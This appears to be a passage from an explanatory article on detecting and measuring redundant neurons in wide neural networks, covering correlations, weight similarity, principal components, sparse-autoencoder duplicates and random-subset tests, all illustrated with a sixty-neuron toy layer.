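# Redundant Representations in Wide Neural Networks: How to Recognise and Measure Neurons That Encode the Same Information

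## What it means for neurons to carry the same information

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. A layer is redundant when the same information is available from more than one of its neurons, or from more than one group of them. Engineers often build layers far wider than the task seems to require. Measuring what the surplus neurons contribute first requires a careful definition of "the same information".

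### A layer as a table of activations

To measure a layer of a trained network, we can record its activations on a set of inputs in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The number of columns is the layer's width, W. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2022) studies several families of image classifiers, including Wide-ResNet-28 networks for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The widest of these Wide-ResNet-28 networks has 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, so the 10,000 test photographs give a table of 10,000 rows and 512 columns.

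The readout is the final linear step, which turns a row of this table into a prediction. For each category, it multiplies every activation in the row by a weight and adds the products. It then predicts the category with the highest total.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a measure of how badly the predictions miss the labels. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the same share on examples held back from training. A network interpolates when its training error is zero or almost zero. Many training recipes also include weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, write the quantity that training minimises as

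average loss over the training examples + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the pull. Among solutions that fit the examples equally well, the penalty favours the one with smaller weights.

### Why extra width is a puzzle

According to classical statistics, a model with more parameters than training examples, such as a very wide network, can fit accidents of its sample that will not recur in new data. Networks can certainly do this. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2022) recounts an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels. The networks reached zero training error, but their test error was no better than guessing. One would expect that widening a network that already interpolates its training data could only make it perform worse on new data.

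Often it helps instead. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained small fully connected networks on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, without weight decay. From 32 neurons per layer upwards, every network fitted the training digits completely. Test accuracy went on rising all the same, from 95.4 per cent at width 32 to 96.7 at width 128 and 96.9 at width 512. It is a small study by a single author, and the gain is modest, but the CIFAR10 networks of Doimo and colleagues point the same way. Their test accuracy climbs from 84.1 per cent with 16 neurons in the last hidden layer to 95.2 with 128 and 96.1 with 512. The early part of that climb needs no special explanation, since the narrowest networks do not yet fit their training data. The last 0.9 points are the puzzling part. (Even these are not a pure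 effect of width, because the experimenters also tuned label smoothing, a softening of the target labels, separately for different widths.)

Researchers often describe this behaviour as one half of a curve called double descent. According to Huang and Deng (2026) in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, test error first falls as capacity grows, then peaks near the point where the model can just interpolate, then falls again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak to a model having just enough freedom to fit its sample, which makes the fit extremely sensitive to noise. It also warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. Johannsen's figures give limited support to this warning, since accuracy stops improving after width 512. They also show no peak, perhaps because the labels were clean. *The Effect of Label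 Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) recounts earlier findings that wrong training labels make the peak much larger.

Researchers disagree about how mysterious this is. Huang and Deng write that a complete theory for nonlinear deep networks "remains elusive". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that there was never much mystery and that simple linear models reproduce the same effects. One example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty on each term that grows with its power. It can fit pure noise perfectly, but it fits a straight line to points that lie on one, because the penalty discourages the use of high powers unless the data require them.

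Wilson's argument explains how a large model can generalise, but not what the additional neurons in a particular layer encode. They may be redundant. Doimo and colleagues report that wide enough last layers split into groups of neurons that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. If that is right, the extra neurons are not fitting accidental patterns in the training data. But if a network improves with width, that does not establish that its neurons are redundant, because the improvement could have other causes.

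### Four relations between neurons

In the simplest relation, neuron B is a scaled copy of neuron A, meaning that B's column in the table is A's column times a constant. If A outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three photographs and B outputs 2, 4 and 6, the readout can drop B, add twice B's weight to A's, and make the same predictions.

A neuron can also be a linear combination of several others without being a copy of any of them. Suppose ten neurons have independent activations with equal variance, and an eleventh outputs their sum. Its correlation with each of the ten is 1/√10, or about 0.32, where 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. A search for highly correlated pairs would miss the eleventh neuron, even though the other ten determine it completely.

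Neither relation guarantees that a random subset of the neurons can stand for the whole layer, meaning that the subset is enough to recover the remaining neurons up to small noise. In the eleven-neuron layer, any ten neurons restore the missing one, but nine are not enough to restore the other two. Copies can fail too. If 98 neurons copy one signal and 2 copy another, every neuron has a perfect duplicate, but ten neurons drawn at random miss the rarer signal about four times in five. Random subsets can also work where there are no copies. If each of 60 neurons mixes the same ten independent signals in its own random proportions, almost any ten neurons are enough to rebuild the other fifty, even though a typical pair has a correlation of only about 0.3, positive or negative.

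In the remaining relation, two neurons share information about the label in any form, linear or not. Suppose neuron u outputs −2, −1, 1 or 2 equally often, neuron v outputs the square of u, and the label records whether u is far from zero (−2 or 2) or near it (−1 or 1). Either neuron alone determines the label, yet their correlation is exactly 0, and a linear readout could use v but not u. This relation can fail even between perfect copies, so it is not merely the loosest of the four. For example, two neurons that both track a photograph's brightness are copies, but they share no information about the label if brightness is unrelated to the category.

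Papers do not always distinguish these relations. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) treats three kinds of finding as evidence of one general property: near-identical neurons in wide networks, random subsets of pretrained networks that lose little accuracy, and a formal division of predictive information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. It describes the wide networks as having groups of nearly identical neurons, evidently referring to the work of Doimo and colleagues. But Doimo and colleagues tested whether whole groups match one another, and groups can match even when no two neurons do, as the 60 mixtures show.

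### A toy layer of sixty neurons

Measurements of redundancy are easy to check by hand in a small artificial layer of 60 neurons. Thirty neurons output a signal s plus noise, and the other thirty output a signal t plus noise. The two signals are independent of each other, and each has variance 1 across inputs. Each neuron's noise has variance 0.1 and is independent of the signals and of every other neuron's noise.

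Each column then has variance 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Two copies of s have only s in common, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/1.1, or 0.91. A copy of s and a copy of t have nothing in common, so their correlation is 0. *Shannon observables* (2025) describes a similar arrangement as possible in real networks, where each subgroup of neurons redundantly encodes a different aspect of the target.

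"Noise" here means variation across inputs that the copies do not share. Two neurons might both respond to wheels, while one also responds slightly to blue skies and the other to a texture in the corner. Down the columns of the table, those extra responses look like independent random disturbances. A trained network is normally deterministic, so running the same photograph through it again gives the same activations, and only combining neurons will average the disturbances away. What counts as noise also depends on the question, since a response to blue skies is noise to someone interested in wheels but may be a signal in its own right.

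In the toy layer the four relations hold to different degrees. No neuron is an exact copy of another. One copy of s accounts for 83 per cent of another's variance (0.91 squared), and all 29 other copies together account for 91 per cent. More copies would barely raise this figure, because the rest is the neuron's private noise. Two neurons drawn at random copy the same signal, and so miss the other, in 49 per cent of draws. Ten neurons all copy the same signal in fewer than one draw in a thousand. How much information a neuron carries about the label depends on which label is chosen. If the label is whether s is positive, the thirty copies of t carry no information about it.

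Averaging thirty copies of s gives a more precise estimate of s than a single copy does. Each copy has independent noise with variance 0.1, so the sum of k copies has noise variance 0.1 × k, and dividing the sum by k reduces this to 0.1/k. The typical size of the noise is the square root of that variance, which is 0.32 for one neuron, 0.10 for ten and 0.06 for thirty. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many copies. A readout can form the average by giving each of the thirty copies a weight of 1/30. Weight decay favours this because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/30 for the average and 1 for a readout that puts a weight of 1 on a single copy.

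These results depend on the noise being independent across copies. If the noise terms of different copies had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average of k copies would be 0.1 × (1 + 0.2(k − 1))/k. For thirty copies that is 0.023, about seven times the independent value, and adding more copies could not bring it below 0.02.

Doimo and colleagues reason in the same way about whole networks. Averaging the predictions of m independently trained networks ideally makes the statistical error fall in proportion to 1/√m, regardless of the total number of weights. They find it less trivial that a single network, trained all at once on a single loss, can behave like such an ensemble. However, the 1/√m scaling describes the size of the noise and doesn't directly determine the number of wrong answers. In their experiments, the gap between a network's test error and that of a large ensemble shrank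 roughly as 1/√W, whereas earlier work by Geiger and colleagues, which they cite, found 1/W in networks trained without weight decay.

### Memorisation and spurious correlations

A model can reach zero training error and still fail in two different ways. One is memorisation, which means fitting individual training examples using features that do not carry over to new ones. The random-label experiment is the pure case, since there was nothing else to learn. Noise can serve this purpose because, as *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) notes, features independent of the label in the population still show associations with it in a finite sample. With 100 examples labelled +1 or −1 and a noise feature of variance 1, the average product of label and feature will typically be about 0.1 in size, where the population value is 0. One such feature helps little with fitting the labels, but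 with thousands of them, each example's pattern of noise is close to unique, and training can attach any label to it.

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not where the network is used. Bayat and colleagues cite networks for detecting COVID-19 from X-ray images that relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down. Testing on new images from the same source would expose memorisation, because those images lack the details the network memorised, but it would not expose reliance on such a cue, which would still predict the label.

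The two failures can also occur together. Bayat and colleagues built artificial data that they compare to telling cows from camels. Each example had a core feature (the animal), a cue (a background of grass or sand) and its own noise. The background agreed with the label in 90 per cent of training examples and half of test examples. Without the noise, the model first relied on the background, then shifted to the animal to get the training examples right where the background and label disagreed. With the noise, it kept relying on the background and memorised those examples, so its training loss went to zero but it failed on new examples of the same kind.

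The term "spurious correlation" is also used in different ways. Doimo's thesis concludes that wide networks learn redundant representations "instead of overfitting to spurious correlation". Its experiments measure error on standard test sets, which come from the same source as the training images, so they provide evidence about memorisation but could not have detected reliance on a cue that both sets share.

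*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives reliance an exact meaning. Let h be the network's prediction, y the correct value, and h̄ the prediction averaged over the cue while the core features stay fixed. If the cue carries no further information about y where the network is used, then

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

where E stands for the average over inputs from the place of use. The network relies on the cue when the last term is above zero, and that term is the price in squared error. In the toy layer, suppose the readout outputs the average copy of s plus the average copy of t, and t turns out to be a background cue. The price is then 1, the full variance of t. Averaging thirty copies has cut the noise around t to 0.0033 and done nothing to reduce that price.

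## Comparing neurons in pairs and counting independent directions

The simplest tests for redundancy compare the columns of the activation table directly. They need a trained network and a set of inputs, but no retraining. Some compare neurons in pairs, and others count the independent directions the whole layer uses. The results depend heavily on how the experimenter prepares the table.

### Preparing the table

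The last hidden layer is a natural place to start because only the linear readout follows it, and Doimo also drew random subsets from this layer. But findings about one layer don't generalize to the others. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026, *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*) found groups of similar neurons in the last convolutional layer and much weaker grouping in the first. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021, *Frivolous Units*) measured individual layers of two kinds of image classifier and found no consistent relationship between depth and redundancy.

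Held-out inputs are the safer choice for the table's rows, because a neuron that responds to a few memorised training photographs may look distinctive on those photographs but like its neighbours on all others. Comparing a table built from training inputs with one built from held-out inputs is also informative. Casper and colleagues found almost no difference between the two in small networks trained on synthetic data. Xu and colleagues pooled the training and test images for one experiment, which would hide any difference.

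A neuron that outputs the same number for every input has no variance, so its correlation with other neurons is undefined. This happens easily with ReLU, a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As Xu and colleagues explain, a neuron that outputs zero for every input receives no training signal, so its weights keep their random starting direction. We should set constant neurons aside and report how many there are, because they are spare width but don't share information with other neurons. Correlations between rarely active neurons are more misleading. If two neurons each respond to only one photograph in 10,000, and both respond to the same one, their correlation is exactly 1.

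A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image, so each kernel produces a map of outputs instead of a single number. Measuring redundancy therefore also requires deciding how to compare these maps. Casper and colleagues treat each map as one neuron and each position in each image as a separate row. Xu and colleagues do the same with 32 kernels applied to 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, which gives almost 55 million rows. These rows are far from independent because neighbouring positions cover nearly the same pixels. Averaging each map over its positions gives one row per image, but it can make different neurons look alike. For example, two kernels that each respond once per image, one always at the top and the other always at the bottom, can have identical averages.

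Finally, any measurement needs a baseline. One option is to shuffle each column separately, which preserves each neuron's range of outputs but breaks its relation to the others. For a convolutional layer, we should move whole images so that neighbouring positions stay together. With 10,000 inputs, two shuffled columns typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.01. With 100 inputs it is about 0.1, and the largest among the 130,816 pairs in a 512-neuron layer will be around 0.4 by chance.

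An untrained network with the same architecture gives a stricter baseline because it shows how much similarity exists before any learning. If a layer of 500 neurons follows a layer of ten, all 500 weighted sums are mixtures of the same ten numbers, whatever the weights are. Casper and colleagues show that in networks with random weights, the expected number of redundant neurons is proportional to the width.

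### Correlations between activations

To compute the correlation of two neurons, we subtract each column's mean, multiply the two columns row by row, average the products, and divide by both standard deviations. We then take the absolute value, because the readout can reverse the sign with a negative weight, so the sign doesn't affect redundancy. Subtracting the mean prevents unrelated neurons from appearing correlated just because their outputs are never negative. For example, two unrelated neurons that each output 0 half the time and 1 half the time have a correlation of 0, but we would get 0.5 if we skipped the subtraction, including in the standard deviations.

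The average correlation over all pairs can hide duplicate neurons. In the toy layer of sixty neurons, 870 of the 1,770 pairs consist of neurons that copy the same signal and have a correlation of 0.91, while the other 900 have a correlation of 0. The average is 0.45, the same as in a layer where every pair was weakly related and no neuron had a duplicate. Casper and colleagues therefore plotted the whole distribution of absolute correlations for the final convolutional layer of AlexNets, an older type of image classifier, at several widths. Two sets of these networks differed only in the size of their random starting weights. As the networks grew wider, the correlations became much stronger in one set but barely changed in the other, although accuracy held up in both, so an extra neuron need not be a near-copy of another.

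The usual next step is to choose a threshold and group neurons whose correlation exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.9, the toy layer forms two groups of thirty. With a threshold of 0.95, it forms sixty groups of one, so the same layer appears to have no redundancy. If the noise variance were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the copies would have a correlation of 0.952, and the two groups would reappear at the 0.95 threshold.

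Two neurons in the same group can also have a correlation below the threshold. If neuron B has a correlation of 0.9 with both A and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. A longer chain can connect neurons that are uncorrelated.

Even with a carefully chosen threshold, pairwise comparison won't reveal neurons that depend on several others at once, like the earlier neuron that output the sum of ten others. The same problem arises with just two. Let A and B be independent neurons with variance 1, and let C output their sum. C's correlation with each is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a pairwise test with a threshold of 0.8 would count all three neurons as distinct.

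### Comparing input weights and merging neurons

We can compare neurons without any data by using their input weights instead of their outputs. For each neuron, we form a vector from its input weights and its bias, the constant it adds to the weighted sum. To find the cosine similarity of two vectors, we multiply them entry by entry, add up the results and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

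When the cosine similarity of two ReLU neurons is exactly 1, one of them is unnecessary. Suppose neuron A has input weights 1 and 2 and bias −1, while neuron B has input weights 2 and 4 and bias −2. The next layer multiplies A's output by 3 and B's by 0.5. B's output is always twice A's, so removing B and raising A's multiplier from 3 to 4 leaves the network's output unchanged.

- For the inputs 1 and 1, A outputs 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 and B outputs 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. Together they contribute 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.
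- B is always twice A, so we can delete B and raise A's outgoing weight to 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. A alone then contributes 4 × 2 = 8.
- For the inputs 0 and 0, both weighted sums are negative and both neurons output 0, so the contribution is 0 before and after the merge.

The merge works for every input because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the next layer has several neurons, we make the same adjustment for each. Xu and colleagues note that the merge is only approximate with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1.

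The comparison has to include the bias. If B's bias were +2, its input weights would still point in the same direction as A's, but it would output 2 when both inputs are 0, while A would output 0. Including the bias lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.67. When two ReLU neurons have a cosine similarity of −1, one outputs 0 whenever the other is active, so they are not copies with the sign reversed. Two tanh neurons whose weights and biases are equal in size and opposite in sign do always give opposite outputs, and we can merge them by subtracting one outgoing weight from the other.

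In *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation*, Chen and Xu (2024) use this to shrink networks. For each neuron, they count the others whose cosine similarity to it is above a chosen threshold. They take the neuron with the highest count as the centre of a group, and repeat with the neurons that remain. They then merge each group into its centre, scaling the outgoing weights as in the example. On CIFAR10, they cut a network to 11.5 per cent of its original parameters while keeping 94 per cent of its original accuracy.

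The 88.5 per cent figure does not measure how much of that network was redundant, because Chen and Xu train the network further between rounds of merging, so the smaller network can relearn some of what it lost. In the manual version of the procedure, they also raise the threshold if the loss jumps after a merge and lower it if the loss hardly moves. This makes sense for compression, but as a measurement, the number of groups then depends on how large an increase in loss the experimenter will tolerate.

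Weight similarity can also understate or overstate how similar two neurons' activations are. Suppose two neurons in the previous layer are copies of each other, and A receives input only from one while B receives input only from the other, with the same weight. The input weights of A and B then have a cosine similarity of 0, although their activations are identical. Now suppose A has input weights 10 and 1, and B has 10 and −1. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but if the first input is always 1 and only the second varies, A rises whenever B falls.

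Xu and colleagues compared both measures in a small network with a single convolutional layer of 32 kernels. Before training, neither the weights nor the outputs formed groups. After the network had fitted all its training digits, both formed groups, and most kernels pointed in one of two opposite directions. Later work on training dynamics explains why weights align. The groups were clearer in the outputs than in the weights, plausibly because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so kernels with somewhat different weights still produce similar maps. The experiment used extremely small starting weights, which encourage such grouping, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is under ordinary training. The comparison with the untrained network is essential because each kernel has only nine weights, and two random lists of nine numbers typically have a cosine similarity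 of about 0.33 in magnitude.

### Counting independent directions

Principal component analysis can detect relations that pairwise comparisons miss. It first finds the weighted combination of neurons that varies most across the inputs, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. It then finds the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many combinations, called components, as neurons. Each component's variance is an eigenvalue of the neurons' covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues add up to the layer's total variance.

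For the three neurons A, B and A + B, the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. Because one eigenvalue is zero, the layer has only two independent directions, although no two of its neurons are copies.

Casper and colleagues define the number of non-redundant neurons as, in principle, the number of non-zero eigenvalues. The other neurons are redundant because a narrower layer could do without them. In practice, even a little private noise makes every eigenvalue positive, so they count the components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance and treat the remaining width as redundant.

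In the toy layer, this count is sensitive to small changes in noise. Thirty copies of a signal with variance 1, each with noise variance v, produce one large eigenvalue of 30 + v and 29 small ones of v. With two such sets, the layer has two large eigenvalues and 58 small ones. At v = 0.05 the total variance is 63, and the two large components account for 60.1 of it, or 95.4 per cent, so two components are enough to reach 95 per cent. At v = 0.1 the total is 66, and the two large components account for only 91.2 per cent. Each further component adds 0.1, so reaching 95 per cent takes another 25, for a total of 27.

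The participation ratio avoids the cut-off. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_W)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_W²)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly k. Small eigenvalues add a little to the numerator and almost nothing to the denominator, so they barely affect the ratio. At v = 0.1, the toy layer has a participation ratio of 66² / (2 × 30.1² + 58 × 0.1²), or about 2.4.

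| Toy layer | Correlation between copies | Components for 90% | Components for 95% | Components for 99% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 0.05 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 2.2 |
| Noise variance 0.1 | 0.91 | 2 | 27 | 54 | 2.4 |
| Noise variance 0.2 | 0.83 | 24 | 42 | 57 | 2.8 |
| Any of these, shuffled | 0 | 54 | 57 | 60 | 60 |

All the rows except the last describe two signals copied thirty times, yet the number of components ranges from 2 to 57. These counts are correct because the additional components describe the neurons' private noise. But anyone looking for a few shared signals could conclude from the 95 per cent rule that almost half the layer is independent. Widening the layer doesn't help, because at v = 0.1 the rule always requires 45 per cent of the neurons. If 600 neurons copied the same two signals, the rule would require 270 components, while the participation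 ratio would stay at 2.4.

Casper and colleagues report similar trends when they allowed up to 15 per cent unexplained variance. This supports their conclusions about how redundancy changes with width, but it doesn't make the count of redundant neurons reliable. In the toy layer at v = 0.1, allowing 10 per cent unexplained variance instead of 5 raises it from 33 to 58.

The participation ratio has a different weakness: it overlooks signals with little variance. In the earlier example of 98 neurons that copy one signal and 2 that copy another, the eigenvalues are 98 and 2 if there is no noise, and the ratio is 1.04. The second signal barely affects the ratio, even if the network needs it to recognise one of the categories. The 95 per cent rule also misses it, because the first component alone explains 98 per cent of the variance.

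Both measures also depend on the scale of each neuron. Multiplying the output of one copy of s by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten would leave the network's predictions unchanged, but at v = 0.1 it would lower the participation ratio from 2.4 to 1.6. Dividing every column by its standard deviation first prevents this, though it also magnifies the noise in neurons that hardly respond to anything. The participation ratio then equals 1 divided by the average squared correlation over all pairs of neurons, including each neuron's correlation of 1 with itself. In the toy layer that average is 0.416, which again gives 2.4. The ratio therefore summarises pairwise correlations without a threshold, but only the full list of eigenvalues shows whether some neurons are exact combinations of others.

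A low count may also be due to the inputs. With fewer inputs than neurons, some eigenvalues must be zero, so 100 photographs give at most 99 components in a layer of 512 neurons. Even 10,000 photographs in ten categories would give at most nine components if all photographs in a category produced the same activations. Subtracting each category's average from the activations for its photographs shows whether the neurons share anything beyond the category.

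### Duplicate features in sparse autoencoders

The largest recent counts of near-duplicates, from October 2026, are of sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a layer's recorded activations. It learns a long list of features and approximates each row of the table as a sum of a few of them. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which is the pattern of activations it adds. There are usually many more features than neurons, and which ones the autoencoder learns depends on its training as well as on the original network.

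Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders of seven types, trained on language models. They counted two features as duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also divided each autoencoder's features into quarters by their average share of the total activation. In the most active quarter, between 0.2 and 3.8 per cent of features had a duplicate, depending on the type of autoencoder, compared with between 0 and 2.8 per cent in the other quarters. But in one configuration, trained on a tiny model of children's stories, 28.6 per cent of features in the most active quarter had a duplicate, with 1.3 million duplicate pairs.

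Counting pairs exaggerates large groups, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of copies. Thirty copies form 435 pairs, and sixty form 1,770. The result also depends on which features are compared. For the ten most active features in standard ReLU autoencoders, Zhang and Wang found that 26 per cent had a duplicate within the most active quarter of features and 93 per cent had one somewhere in the autoencoder.

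Silent features cause a different problem from silent neurons. They often stay close to their random starting directions, and Zhang and Wang found that many of those directions match one another, which adds to the count of duplicates. Removing pairs with a silent feature eliminated less than 1 per cent of the duplicates in one type of autoencoder and 52 per cent in another. Whether a feature counts as silent depends on the sample. Zhang and Wang used about 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so a feature active once in 100,000 tokens would usually appear silent.

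They also varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With silent features removed, the most active quarter of features contained the most duplicates in 72 to 83 per cent of autoencoders at every setting. This shows that the location of the duplicates is stable, but not their number. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) uses a stricter definition, the share of features whose closest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.9, so we can't compare its figures directly with counts at 0.7.

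Studies that match features between two autoencoders, rather than looking for duplicates within one, give some evidence of how much the threshold can change the count. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), half of the closest matches had a cosine similarity above 0.854, but only 34.7 per cent had one above 0.90. Raising the threshold from 0.854 to 0.90 would therefore remove almost a third of the matches. Lowering the threshold doesn't always raise the count. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a rule that accepts a match only if neither feature has another partner above the threshold, so a lower threshold can give a feature a second partner and eliminate a match that previously counted.

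*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a bound on the number of similar pairs that holds for any threshold τ. The share of pairs whose cosine similarity is at least τ in absolute value can't exceed the average squared cosine similarity divided by τ². The same bound applies to correlations between neurons, and it works well in the toy layer. The average squared correlation between different neurons there is 0.406, so at most 50.2 per cent of pairs can reach 0.9, and 49.2 per cent do. The bound is much less useful for a large autoencoder. With 65,536 features for a layer of 768 activations, the directions are so crowded that even in the best possible arrangement, the bound would allow about 170 partners per feature at a threshold of 0.7.

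These duplicate counts have a more serious problem: they compare only what features add once they are active, whereas two ReLU neurons can be merged only if their input weights match. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder weights correspond to a neuron's input weights, and the decoder directions correspond to its outgoing weights. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) demonstrates the problem with an artificial control that reassigns the encoder weights among the features but leaves the decoder directions alone. Each feature's decoder direction keeps a cosine similarity of 1 with the original, even though the feature's activations change.

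This also happens without tampering. Zhang and Wang describe two features with a decoder similarity of 0.74, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. In a wider sample, 21.5 per cent of duplicate pairs were active in largely separate places. By the definition of redundancy used for neurons, such features aren't copies, because we can predict little about one feature's activation from the other's.

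Duplicate features also don't show that the underlying neurons are redundant. An autoencoder can learn the same direction twice from a layer in which every neuron is independent. It can also describe a highly redundant layer without any duplicates. In the toy layer, it could capture both signals with one direction spread evenly over the thirty copies of s and another spread evenly over the thirty copies of t. These directions are at right angles, so they aren't duplicates.

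## Testing whether a random subset can stand for the whole layer

To test whether a few randomly chosen neurons can do the work of a whole layer, we can silence the others and measure how much the network's performance drops. Correlated pairs and counts of independent directions describe the layer's structure, but they don't measure this drop. Doimo and colleagues built their study of wide image classifiers around the silencing experiment. They call a random subset a clone if it is large enough to stand for the whole layer, differing from it only by small, uncorrelated noise. The critical size is the smallest number of randomly drawn neurons that forms a clone.

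### Silencing the rest of the layer

The experiment starts from a trained network and changes none of its weights:

1. Draw w neurons at random from the last hidden layer and set the activations of all the others to zero.
2. Keep the readout as it is, and measure the error on the training set and on the test set.
3. Repeat for many random draws at each value of w. Doimo and colleagues took 500.
4. Train more networks of the same width from different random starting weights, average their outputs, and measure the test error of this ensemble. The main experiments used 20 networks.
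5. Subtract the ensemble's test error from that of the subsets, and plot the difference against w on logarithmic axes.

The ensemble's error is an estimate of the best result that extra width could achieve. On logarithmic axes, a difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/√w appears as a straight line with a slope of −1/2.

Doimo and colleagues ran the experiment on the 512-neuron CIFAR10 network, on a similar network with 1,024 neurons for CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 categories), and on a fully connected network with 512 neurons in each of its four hidden layers. The fully connected network classified MNIST digits as odd or even from ten numbers that summarise each image. They also tested DenseNet40, an image classifier with a different design and 1,408 neurons in its last hidden layer.

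In every case, each added neuron cuts the error sharply until the subset reaches the critical size. Beyond that size, the curve is shallower, the distance from the ensemble's error shrinks roughly as 1/√w, and a subset of w neurons makes about as many test errors as a complete network trained with w neurons in its last layer. This match is surprising because the readout learned to use all the neurons together. The comparison isn't quite like for like, though, because the subset still receives its input from the wide network's earlier layers, while the narrow network is narrow throughout.

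Subsets above the critical size also classify almost every training example correctly. Doimo and colleagues treat this as the first of three signatures of redundancy, and they take the critical size to be that of the smallest subset that still interpolates the training set. This signature alone doesn't show what kind of information the neurons share, because a network could in principle spread either memorised details or general features over many neurons.

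Silencing neurons can also make a good subset look bad. Suppose the readout of the toy layer averages the thirty copies of s and predicts "high" when the average exceeds 0.5. If we silence 25 of the copies, the average over all thirty falls to about a sixth of its former value, and s has to exceed about 3 before the readout predicts "high". The five surviving copies still track s closely, and multiplying the new average by six would repair the prediction. Passing this test is therefore informative, but a failure may be due to the old readout, which we can check by training a new one on the surviving neurons.

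### Rebuilding the layer from a subset

The other two signatures don't involve the readout at all. Doimo and colleagues tried to predict all W activations from the w activations in the subset, using a linear map:

x̂ = A x_w

Here x_w is the list of the subset's activations for one input, x̂ is the list of W predicted activations, and A is a table of W × w numbers. They chose A by ridge regression, which minimises

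sum over inputs of ‖x − A x_w‖² + 10⁻⁸ ‖A‖²

where x is the list of true activations and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The tiny penalty keeps the solution stable when some columns of the activation table are nearly dependent on others, and otherwise makes almost no difference.

The second signature is an R² near 1. Doimo and colleagues computed R² for each neuron and averaged the results, weighting each neuron by its variance, so neurons with little variance have little effect on the average. This weighted average equals 1 minus the ratio of the residuals' total variance to the layer's total variance.

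The third signature concerns the residuals, the parts of the activations that the map fails to predict. If C_ij is the covariance of the residuals of neurons i and j across inputs, their correlation is

ρ_ij = C_ij / (√(C_ii C_jj) + 10⁻⁸)

where the small constant prevents division by almost zero. Doimo and colleagues took the absolute value of ρ_ij, averaged it over all pairs of different neurons, and repeated this for 100 random subsets. If the subset lacks a signal that several other neurons share, the residuals of those neurons rise and fall together. If the subset contains every shared signal, only each neuron's private noise remains, and the residuals are uncorrelated.

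In the networks for digits, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, R² grew almost in proportion to subset size up to about 6, 20 and 60 neurons respectively. The residuals of these small subsets were large and clearly correlated. Around the critical size, R² came close to 1 and the average correlation fell almost to zero.

We need both a high R² and uncorrelated residuals, because either can be misleading alone. In a layer of sixty independent neurons, the residuals are uncorrelated whatever subset we draw, but the subset can't predict the other neurons. In the earlier layer, where 98 neurons copy one signal and 2 copy another, a subset that misses the rarer signal still reaches an R² of 0.98. The average residual correlation doesn't expose the problem either, because only one of the 4,950 pairs is correlated, so we should also check the largest correlations. If the network needs the rarer signal to classify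 some of its examples, missing it should also raise the subset's training error.

### The toy layer under the same test

In the toy layer, we can calculate exactly what result a successful test would give. Suppose the subset contains k copies of s, and we use them to predict the copies we left out.

| Copies of s in the subset | R² for a left-out copy | Correlation between the residuals of two left-out copies |
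|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The average of five copies contains s plus noise of variance 0.1/5 = 0.02. The best prediction of s from this average leaves 0.02/1.02, or 0.0196, of the variance of s unexplained. The residual of each left-out copy is this unexplained part of s, which is common to all of them, plus the copy's own noise of variance 0.1. The correlation between two residuals is therefore 0.0196/(0.0196 + 0.1), or 0.16.

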